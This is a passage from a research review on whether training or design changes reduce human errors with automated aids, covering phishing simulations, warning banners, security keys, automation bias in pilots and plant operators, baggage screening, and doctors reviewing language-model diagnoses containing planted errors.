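Three years later the group published *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), a trial that comes closer to separating the effect of training from the effect of learning that one has failed. The 4,554 employees in the trial received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Some who entered their login details saw a training page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. A third group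 got both, and the control group was told nothing. The table covers the people in these groups who failed at least once.

| Response to a failure | People who failed | Failed twice | Failed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

This is good controlled evidence that embedded training can reduce repeated failures, although the counts are small (ten people, or 7.9%, in the control group and one person, or 0.7%, in the trained group). But the warning email, which taught nothing about phishing, prevented failures about as well as the page and reduced clicks more. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works by reminding people of the threat, and that its content adds little.

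Interviews with 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least twice, support this view. Almost none had read the training material. The few who had, including some who had fallen for all three lures, said they already knew the rules. They described clicking through a mass of email without thinking about phishing, the same kind of lapse the nurse made with the syringe.

The warning email carried a threat and went to the manager, so its effect may come from that pressure and not only from the reminder. A reminder that soon wears off would still help explain why the two Swiss trials disagree, because the lures came a few weeks apart in the second trial but were spread over more than a year in the first.

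The second trial also tested some obvious improvements. Sending the lesson the next morning, when the employee might have more time, worked about as well as showing it immediately. Offering a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email did not increase reports. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice had no detectable benefit, though few people in the trial had failed twice.

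### The case for training

Failures have fallen by more than half during some training programmes. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year of phishing simulations with immediate feedback. The share of simulated attacks that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. These figures compare different months, so the fall could be due to lures that were easier to spot.

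The study's figures on new employees are a better argument for security courses. While they were settling in, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of successful attacks, so a newcomer was at least three times as likely to be deceived as an established colleague. Newcomers may not know what the employer's genuine emails look like, and a course could teach them.

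Training may also encourage people to report phishing even if it doesn't stop them clicking. In their poster *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) say that interactive training increased reporting by 37% compared with a control group. This is a relative figure, so the absolute change could be small. Their later paper, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), has a much more negative title. The two are compatible if training affects reporting more than clicking.

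Better training pages might also help. In the university study, clicking once no longer made people noticeably more likely to click again when the page used emotional framing or explained mental shortcuts and also urged them to report suspicious emails. But each page was paired with a particular phishing email, so the email may have made the difference. A randomised trial of different pages would be worth running before anyone gives up on embedded training, though the trial would still have to get people to read the pages.

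### Warning banners

The first Swiss trial tested a change to the email program on the same staff. It randomly assigned a third of employees to see no warning on the simulated emails, a third to see a short banner saying the email looked suspicious, and a third to see a longer banner that also gave reasons, such as a mismatch between the sender's name and address.

| Banner | Clicks | Share of about 39,000 emails |
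|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10.1% |
| Short | 1,427 | 3.6% |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 3.3% |

The short banner reduced clicks by 6.5 points, while the training page in the same trial increased them by about one point. Few studies compare design and education so directly, with random assignment, the same lures and the same measure of success. Adding reasons in the longer banner made no significant difference, which again suggests that most staff needed a prompt more than an explanation.

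The trial conditions favored the banners, because the company put them only on simulated phishing emails and every banner was therefore correct. A real filter also flags some genuine messages, which could cause alert fatigue. Lain and colleagues call for tests that also put banners on legitimate emails. Until someone runs them, 6.5 points is probably best treated as an optimistic estimate.

### Pooling reports from staff

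A banner is meant to make each employee check more often, while a reporting button lets one employee's check protect others. If someone reports a suspicious email, the security team can block it or remove copies from other inboxes, so colleagues who haven't opened it no longer have to spot the fraud themselves.

The Swiss company gave such a button to about 21,000 employees. Around 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, probably including one within five minutes. Even if each person had only an 8% chance of reporting, the probability that nobody did would be

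0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002.

A phishing email will almost certainly get both a click and a report, so the benefit of reporting depends on how quickly the security team acts.

Staff were right in 68% of their reports, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. Software sorted most of the rest, leaving about 1.5 emails a day for people to examine. Over the last five months, reports and a search for similar emails identified 252 real phishing campaigns with 28,830 messages. Employees kept reporting throughout the study, and those who heard from the company that they had correctly spotted a malicious email went on to report more.

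*Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study at the retailer Walmart, also found many employees willing to report phishing. Of more than 50,000 employees sent simulated phishing, 16.8% reported it and 7.2% clicked. Neither study had a comparison group that had no way to report, so neither can show how many successful attacks reporting prevented.

### Making a stolen password useless

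Banners and reporting buttons still need somebody to notice a suspicious email, while certain login methods protect an account even if nobody does. A password manager stores each password with the web address where it belongs and fills it in only at that address. If an employee follows a link to a perfect copy of her hospital's login page at a different address, the password box stays empty. The empty box is only a warning, because she can still copy the password in by hand.

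A hardware security key can protect an employee's account even after she has given away her password. When she logs in, the website sends a challenge, and the key answers with a digital signature that is valid only for that site's address. A thief who has her password but not her key can't produce the signature, and a fake site at another address can't collect one that the real site would accept. A code sent to her phone gives weaker protection, because she can be fooled into typing it into a fake site along with her password.

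Ho and colleagues recommend hardware keys and password managers, which they think are probably a better use of money than more training. UC San Diego's summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, recommends "two-factor authentication" more broadly, which would include the weaker codes. The trial tested none of these methods. The argument for them rests on how they work, and the researchers acknowledge that they bring practical difficulties.

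An employer that adopts security keys should also stop judging its defences by clicks alone, because staff might click on as many links as before while thieves get into far fewer accounts. In the safety hierarchy, a key is an engineering control, so it can work even if staff get no better at checking their email.

A security key protects only the login. Three of the eight lures in the first Swiss trial carried a malicious attachment instead of a link, and a key does not block attachments. The company also planned a lure that imitated a fake message from the chief executive, but cancelled it after it confused staff. If a criminal asks an accountant to send a supplier's next payment to a new bank account, she may already be logged in with her key, and she still has to ring the supplier to check the request.

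## Pilots, plant operators and baggage screeners: practice with known errors

Pilots, plant operators and baggage screeners spend much of their time watching for faults that rarely occur. A pilot monitors instruments that a computer is also monitoring, a plant operator confirms diagnoses that are usually right, and a baggage screener looks for weapons in thousands of bags that contain none. Training has worked better in these jobs than in hospitals or email security, provided that people practise on actual failures. In one experiment, operators who had already encountered a wrong diagnosis were less than a quarter as likely to accept another as those who had only been warned. But people become more careful mainly about the kind of failure they have encountered, and baggage screeners probably need to continue some of their practice for as long as they do the job.

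### Errors of omission and commission

An automated aid can cause two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, the user misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks an overheating engine because no alarm sounded. In an error of commission, the user follows a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it or despite contradictory information, as when a pilot responds to a false alarm by shutting down a healthy engine whose gauges are normal.

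*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

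Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or about two thirds. On average they thought its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so too much trust in the aid doesn't explain their errors.

The aid nevertheless improved performance overall, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. On the 88 events it handled properly, it added 11.2 correct responses, or 0.127 per event. On the 12 events where it failed, it cost 6.2, or 0.516 per event. If people behaved the same way however often the aid failed, and if every mistake mattered equally, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on more than

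0.127 / (0.127 + 0.516) ≈ 20% of events.

In a cockpit some mistakes matter far more than others, so the tolerable failure rate could be much lower.

### A lesson, a prompt and a second person

Skitka then tested three possible remedies on the same task. The 144 students formed 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. In a pair, both students were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Each crew also received one of three briefings.

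| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.31 |
| You must check, and here are the two errors people make with such aids and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

The lesson about errors reduced errors of commission by about a third compared with the first briefing, and the difference from the second briefing was also statistically significant. The "Verify" prompt and the second person had no detectable effect. None of the three remedies reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

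In this experiment, education did better than a design change, the reverse of what the first Swiss phishing trial found. The prompts may explain the difference. The company put its warning banners only on suspicious emails, while "Verify" appeared beside both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't help the students decide which ones to check. It also couldn't help when the aid failed to announce an event, because there was no instruction for it to appear beside.

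Adding a second person did not help, much as with nurses' compulsory double checks. People often make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and the co-pilots may also have been too busy with their multiplication. A parallel study of two-person pilot crews at NASA found that these errors persisted, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports the same findings on training and crews, but it appears to be the published version of this experiment rather than a replication. Even the best-briefed group followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The students did the task straight after the briefing, so the experiment didn't test whether the lesson would have helped them a month later.

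The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiment supports this if "prevented" means eliminated. But a short lesson did reduce one of the two kinds of error, so the experiment doesn't show that training is useless.

### Meeting the failure in training

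Skitka's lesson only described the aid's failures. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether experiencing them helps. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. This let the researchers record what each student had opened before accepting a diagnosis.

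In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey told all 24 participants that their diagnostic aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, half of them also saw the aid raise no alarm for two of ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they noticed. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, later missed another, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

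| Behaviour in the test | Only told that the aid could fail | Also met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups had only about a dozen people each, but the gap at the first missed alarm is too large to put down to chance. It had almost disappeared by the second, apparently because the untrained group had learned the same lesson from the first miss. In a real plant, that first miss could cause an accident, whereas training lets operators learn from an overlooked fault that does no harm.

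This training did not make participants check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and they accepted the wrong one about equally often. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function of an aid. An employer would first need to know how its aid fails, and would need new exercises whenever an update changed those failures.

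The clearest evidence on wrong diagnoses comes from a larger experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010). The 88 participants were students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults without the aid. The researchers warned all of them to check every diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

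Nine of the 44 students who had not encountered a failure earlier in the session accepted the final wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The difference of 16 percentage points is far larger than the four points typical of educational meetings, but it is based on only 11 students who made the error. The number of correct diagnoses between the earlier failure and the final wrong diagnosis made no detectable difference.

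Students who experienced the early failure lost trust in the aid and regained it after about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. In the longer, two-hour sessions, they opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who had experienced no early failure. Nobody tested them again after a week or a month.

The simulation also gave unusually clear feedback. If a student accepted a wrong diagnosis, the repair failed and the alarm light stayed red. In many kinds of review, nobody tells the checker about an error she let through, so she could encounter dozens of failures at work without learning from any of them. An exercise with known errors can give her that feedback.

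### Opening the right readings without taking them in

Reichenbach and colleagues questioned each student immediately after the final diagnosis. Of the 11 who had wrongly accepted it, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened every one, but four of them could not correctly say what they had seen, and three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower than normal. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't clearly explain why he had followed it anyway.

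The researchers compare this to looking without seeing. It was much rarer among the 77 students who caught the wrong diagnosis. Only four of them could not recall everything they had checked. Similarly, in the earlier experiment with missed alarms, about a fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it.

A forcing function that made students open every relevant reading could therefore have helped at most the six who skipped some. Asking students to enter the nitrogen flow might have helped more, because they would have had to read the number. The experiment did not test this.

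### Changing the advice instead of the operator

Designers can also change what an aid displays. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on an aircraft. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots made better decisions with either aid when it was right, but did worse than with no aid when it was wrong, even though the way the aircraft felt contradicted it. The harm was greater with the aid that gave recommendations.

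A study of military command decisions produced similar results. The Berlin experiments give less clear support to the idea that an aid is safer when it gives information and leaves the decision to the user. Manzey and colleagues gave 56 students either no aid or one of three versions. One only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated version carried out the repair once the student agreed. Automation bias appeared with all three and did not depend on how much the aid did.

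In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, people spent longer checking an aid that would act on its own unless they stopped it. The extra checking may have come from the timing, though, because they had a fixed period in which to object. Removing recommendations therefore isn't a dependable way to make people check, and it loses some of the benefit when the aid is right.

### Why people miss rare targets

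Baggage screeners can make errors even without advice from a machine. A screener looks at an X-ray image for a few seconds and decides whether someone should search the bag, and the answer is almost always no. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, simulated this task by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. The tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

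Later experiments point to an explanation other than boredom. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, concluded that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they answer "yes", but are no worse at telling a target from a harmless object. A screener who finds a weapon in every second bag will report a vague dark shape, but if she hasn't found one for months, she will probably decide that the same shape is a hairdryer.

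Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 items, of which 10 are faulty. On average, she would miss 0.7 faults at the miss rate for common targets and three at the rate for rare ones. The number of false alarms depends on how different faulty and sound items look to her. The table assumes that her impression of how suspicious an item looks follows a bell curve for each kind of item, with equal spreads and means three standard deviations apart.

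| Result for 1,000 items with 10 faults | Threshold set when faults are common | Threshold set when faults are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Faults missed | 0.7 | 3 |
| Sound items wrongly reported | 63 | 7 |
| Total mistakes | About 64 | About 10 |

The inspector who misses more faults makes far fewer mistakes in total. Her higher threshold would be sensible if a missed fault did no more harm than a false alarm, but a missed bomb does vastly more harm than an unnecessary bag search. In the table, lowering the threshold again finds 2.3 more faults and adds 56 false alarms. An employer that wants staff to find those faults has to give them time for the extra searches and not penalise them for false alarms.

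Later studies differed on how much of the effect comes from haste. People who have answered "no" hundreds of times may press it again before they can stop themselves. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used images closer to real baggage, volunteers still missed many rare targets even though they could correct their answers. An undo button is cheap and worth having, but it won't help a screener who doesn't realise she has missed something.

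### Practice bursts, X-ray lessons and planted threats

In the 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of getting volunteers to lower their threshold. Most failed, but short bursts of practice worked. In these bursts, targets were common and volunteers learned after each answer whether it was right. They kept the lower threshold when they went back to rare targets without feedback.

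Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tried this with 125 American recruits finishing their training. The recruits searched three sets of simulated bags in which threats were rare, then a set with feedback in which half the bags contained a threat, and finally another set with rare threats. They detected more threats in the final set than in the first three. Ordinary practice may explain part of the gain, because all the recruits completed the sets in the same order. The study also did not track them through months of real shifts.

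A burst temporarily changes how often screeners expect to find a weapon. It resembles training, but it doesn't teach them anything new about what weapons look like. If months of bags without weapons raise the threshold again, the airport will have to build more bursts into the working day, which makes them partly a change to the job.

Computer-based X-ray training does teach a skill. A knife seen end-on can look like a thin line, and most recruits have never seen the parts of a homemade bomb, let alone an X-ray of them. In training, screeners see many threats from different angles and learn which ones they missed. Koller and colleagues (2008) found that regular sessions substantially improved detection among European airport screeners, including detection of objects similar to those in the training. Education should work best here, because screeners lack knowledge they need for every bag.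 But a good score on a test full of threats doesn't show that a screener will find a threat that appears only once in a year of ordinary bags.

Airports can also plant fake threats in ordinary work. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, she sees a message that it was artificial, and if she lets the bag through, she sees a message that she missed it. These inserted images change the job by making threats more common. They also give screeners feedback and let airports measure how many threats each screener catches.

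How much planted threats change the screener's job depends on how often they appear. If the software plants a threat in one bag in 50, threats are still rare, and the 2005 results suggest that the screener would miss between 16% and 30% of them. Planting threats in half of all bags would bring the miss rate closer to 7%, but the queue would hardly move. A short practice session away from the queue can include threats in half the bags without delaying passengers.

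Planted threats are also a less precise measure than they look. Suppose that a screener catches 32 of the 40 threats the software plants in a month, or 80%. The standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 40) ≈ 0.063,

so her true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 68% to 92%. A manager who ranked screeners by a single month's results would mostly be ranking their luck. The figures could also flatter everyone if the inserted pictures looked slightly artificial, because screeners might learn to recognise the software's weapons without getting any better at finding real ones.

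## Doctors reviewing suggestions from language models

A doctor can now describe a case to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, and get a likely diagnosis with reasons and suggested tests, but must then decide whether to believe it. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, doctors with 20 hours of training on such systems still scored 14 percentage points lower when half the suggestions contained errors. In a second trial by the same group, trained doctors scored about eight points higher when they also saw an accuracy figure and a traffic-light rating for each suggestion. Neither trial measured the effect of the training, and the traffic-light rating gave doctors new evidence as well as a reminder to check.

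### Experience and wrong suggestions

Accepting a wrong suggestion is an error of commission, and researchers had observed it among doctors using older kinds of medical AI. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale. Each image came with a grade attributed to an AI system, and some of those grades were deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) includes the experiment in a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

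| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct grade, but they still got more than half of these images wrong. The exact figures are uncertain because there were 27 people split into three groups, and Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than proof.

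Newer studies have found similar results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, found that more experienced practitioners tended to rely more on their own judgment, and that time pressure increased the influence of the AI's prediction. In a dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced primary care doctors did, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics. Junior doctors need years to gain that experience, but hospitals can offer them training in the meantime.

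### Trained doctors and planted errors

A group led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested doctors who had taken such a course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The doctors' 20 hours of AI literacy training covered what language models can do, how to word prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically.

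Each of the 44 doctors then had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. All could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. Three physicians graded each doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each diagnosis, and the tests proposed, without knowing which group the doctor was in.

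Doctors who received only unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The accuracy of doctors' first-choice diagnoses differed more, by 18.3 points.

These averages understate the effect of a single bad suggestion, because three of the six cases contained no error. If the errors did no harm in those three cases, the loss in the other three was

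14.0 / 0.5 = 28 points.

Some doctors also never looked at the suggestions. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal's summary service. If the errors affected only those doctors, their scores on a flawed case fell by an average of about 28 / 0.7 = 40 points. The same calculation from the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points gives 33, which is still large.

All 44 doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or 30. The result does show that doctors were still quite susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of teaching that covered critical evaluation.

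Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection to the trial, arguing that wrong information from any source would mislead doctors in the same way. A doctor who reads a false statement in a textbook, or hears one from a specialist she trusts, may also reach the wrong diagnosis. The trial compared wrong AI advice with correct AI advice, so it can't show that doctors trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague.

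*Stuck on Suggestions* gives a little evidence that people may adopt advice from an algorithm more readily than people in earlier research adopted advice from other people. A direct test would give two groups of doctors the same flawed suggestion, attributed to ChatGPT in one group and to a consultant in the other.

The dispute affects what a course should teach. If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, general training in testing a diagnosis against the facts of the case may matter more than lessons on how language models work. The dispute has less bearing on the risk to patients, since a wrong suggestion can mislead a doctor whatever the psychological explanation.

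### What the training contributed

The same group had already run a trial of access to a language model, from December 2024 to May 2025. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 doctors, all trained in using language models, completed it. Those with access to the model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

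The trial randomised access to the model, not education, so it shows that access helped trained doctors. It did not test whether the model would have helped untrained doctors just as much, though the abstract concludes that the result underlines the "critical need for AI education".

An American trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) seems to provide the missing comparison, because its doctors had taken no similar course and gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes this contrast in its discussion and suggests that training may increase the benefit of AI.

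| Trial | Score with the model | Score without it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| American doctors, no course | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Lahore doctors, 20-hour course | 71% | 43% | About 83% |

The table gives little support to that suggestion. With the model, the trained doctors in Lahore scored slightly lower than the untrained Americans. Their gain was larger because their colleagues without the model scored much lower than the Americans without it, which left more room for improvement. The trials also took place in different countries and used different versions of the model, so the comparison is very weak evidence about the effect of training.

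In the trial with planted errors, doctors who received flawed suggestions in half their cases scored 73%, compared with 43% for the earlier group that had no AI. If the doctors and cases in the two trials were similar, an aid with many errors was still better than none. Only a trial that included both groups could establish this.

A useful course would need to help doctors recognise which suggestions to reject, because teaching them to distrust the model would not be enough. In the access trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. But according to LUMS, the Lahore university, doctors outscored the model in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to have missed.

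A short lesson may not teach medical students to recognize when AI is helping them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they seem to have noticed its influence without knowing whether it was helping.

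This pilot had no untrained group either. To measure the value of a course, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to take it or not, then give both groups the same mix of right and wrong suggestions.

### A traffic light for each suggestion

The Lahore group's next trial tested a change to the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 trained doctors into two groups. Each doctor judged six vignettes and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. One group saw only the suggestions. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each suggestion.

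According to the Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry record for the trial, the software chooses the colour by averaging confidence ratings for the suggestion from three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The light is red if the mean is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, for example, a mean rating of 80% would produce a red light and 95% an orange one.

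Doctors who had the accuracy figure and the traffic light scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval runs from a negligible improvement to one about as large as the loss in the group's previous trial. Since all the doctors were trained, the gain is what the aid added to training. The written-justification prompt in the American antibiotics trial added to teaching in much the same way.

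The headline score averages three cases with wrong suggestions and three with right ones, which could hide a cost. A gain of 15.2 points on the wrong suggestions and no change on the right ones would produce the reported average. So would a gain of 20 points on the wrong suggestions and a loss of 4.8 on the right ones, if warnings made doctors doubt good advice:

(20 − 4.8) / 2 = 7.6.

In a clinic, the difference between these two possibilities could decide whether the aid is worth having. Suppose that the model is wrong in one case in ten, not one in two. The first possibility would then raise the average score by 1.5 points, while the second would change it by

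0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 4.8 ≈ −2.3 points.

The aid would then do more harm than good. A hospital therefore needs separate results for right and wrong suggestions before it can predict the effect on its own doctors. The researchers planned to compare results by the colour of the signal, which would help.

It would also need to know how long the extra checking takes. The registered outcomes were the quality of a doctor's reasoning and the accuracy of her first-choice diagnosis, and did not include the time she took. The session allowed about 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, and a doctor with less time might ignore an orange light.

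### New information or better presentation

Qazi and colleagues call their aid a behavioural nudge, which usually means changing how people see a choice without changing the options or the facts. But the traffic light also gave doctors new information, because it drew on three other assessments that the control group didn't see. A doctor could have improved her score just by following green lights and distrusting red ones, without looking again at the patient's symptoms.

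The accuracy figure was closer to a pure nudge. It was the same for every case, so it didn't help doctors decide which suggestions to doubt. It resembled the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment, which appeared beside every instruction and had no detectable effect. The traffic light was more like the warning banners on suspicious emails, which reduced clicks substantially. The information in the ratings therefore probably produced most of the gain, but the trial can't confirm this because it tested both cues together. A further trial could test whether the colours add anything by showing one group the ratings as plain text and another the same ratings with coloured lights.

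Planted errors may also have made the ratings look more useful than they would be in practice. The researchers planted the errors by altering ChatGPT's suggestions, and one of the three models that rated them was GPT-5.1, which had written the originals. It could probably detect an answer that differed from what it would have written, but it seems less likely to detect its own mistakes, and models from other companies may share some of those. Real errors could therefore get a green light more often than planted ones.

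Experiments that vary the format of advice come closer to testing the effect of presentation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 American critical-care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The advice came from a specialised prediction model, not a language model, and was often poor in these cases. Five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

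| What physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation made significantly better decisions than those who saw options to avoid. The researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving them more to work out. Physicians who saw a single poor recommendation often changed it to a similar but better treatment, such as a slightly different dose of fluid. Some wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. Some who saw several options found the conflicting suggestions confusing.

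Format can therefore make a difference, although the three formats also gave physicians different facts, and none was significantly better than no advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, likewise found no significant benefit from either a language model's standard answer or a list of possible diagnoses, compared with no advice.

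### When the cue is wrong

A cue that helps doctors accept good advice can also make bad advice more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using an AI system that cites medical sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the AI's answer and citations. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could change their own answer.

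Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only the AI was right at first.

| Situation | Physician thought a citation supported the AI | Physician thought no citation did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
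| AI wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Citations were useful evidence overall. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A green light on a wrong suggestion could have a similar effect.

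The physicians decided for themselves which citations were supportive, so the comparison was not randomised. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. To test whether the citations themselves mislead, researchers could randomly attach better or worse sources to the same wrong answer.

### Who answers first

All the physicians in that study committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, but they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted with a wrong one. Answering first doesn't always stop doctors from deferring to a wrong answer, though they might have deferred more often if they had seen the AI's answer at the start.

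In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI tool for dermatology. Physicians' accuracy held steady overall, even when the tool gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. But according to Columbia DBMI, clinicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomised 70 American physicians to see a language model's analysis before or after giving their own. In both groups, the software could then compare the two analyses and point out disagreements. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Before seeing the AI's analysis, the second group scored 75% using only conventional resources. On the final diagnosis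 and next steps, the decisions that matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

The two findings are compatible. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the model alone scored 87%, so physicians who deferred to it usually gained. Seeing the model's answer first is most dangerous when that answer is wrong, which their trial was not designed to test. The trial was designed to detect a ten-point difference between the two groups, so it could have missed a smaller advantage for either order.

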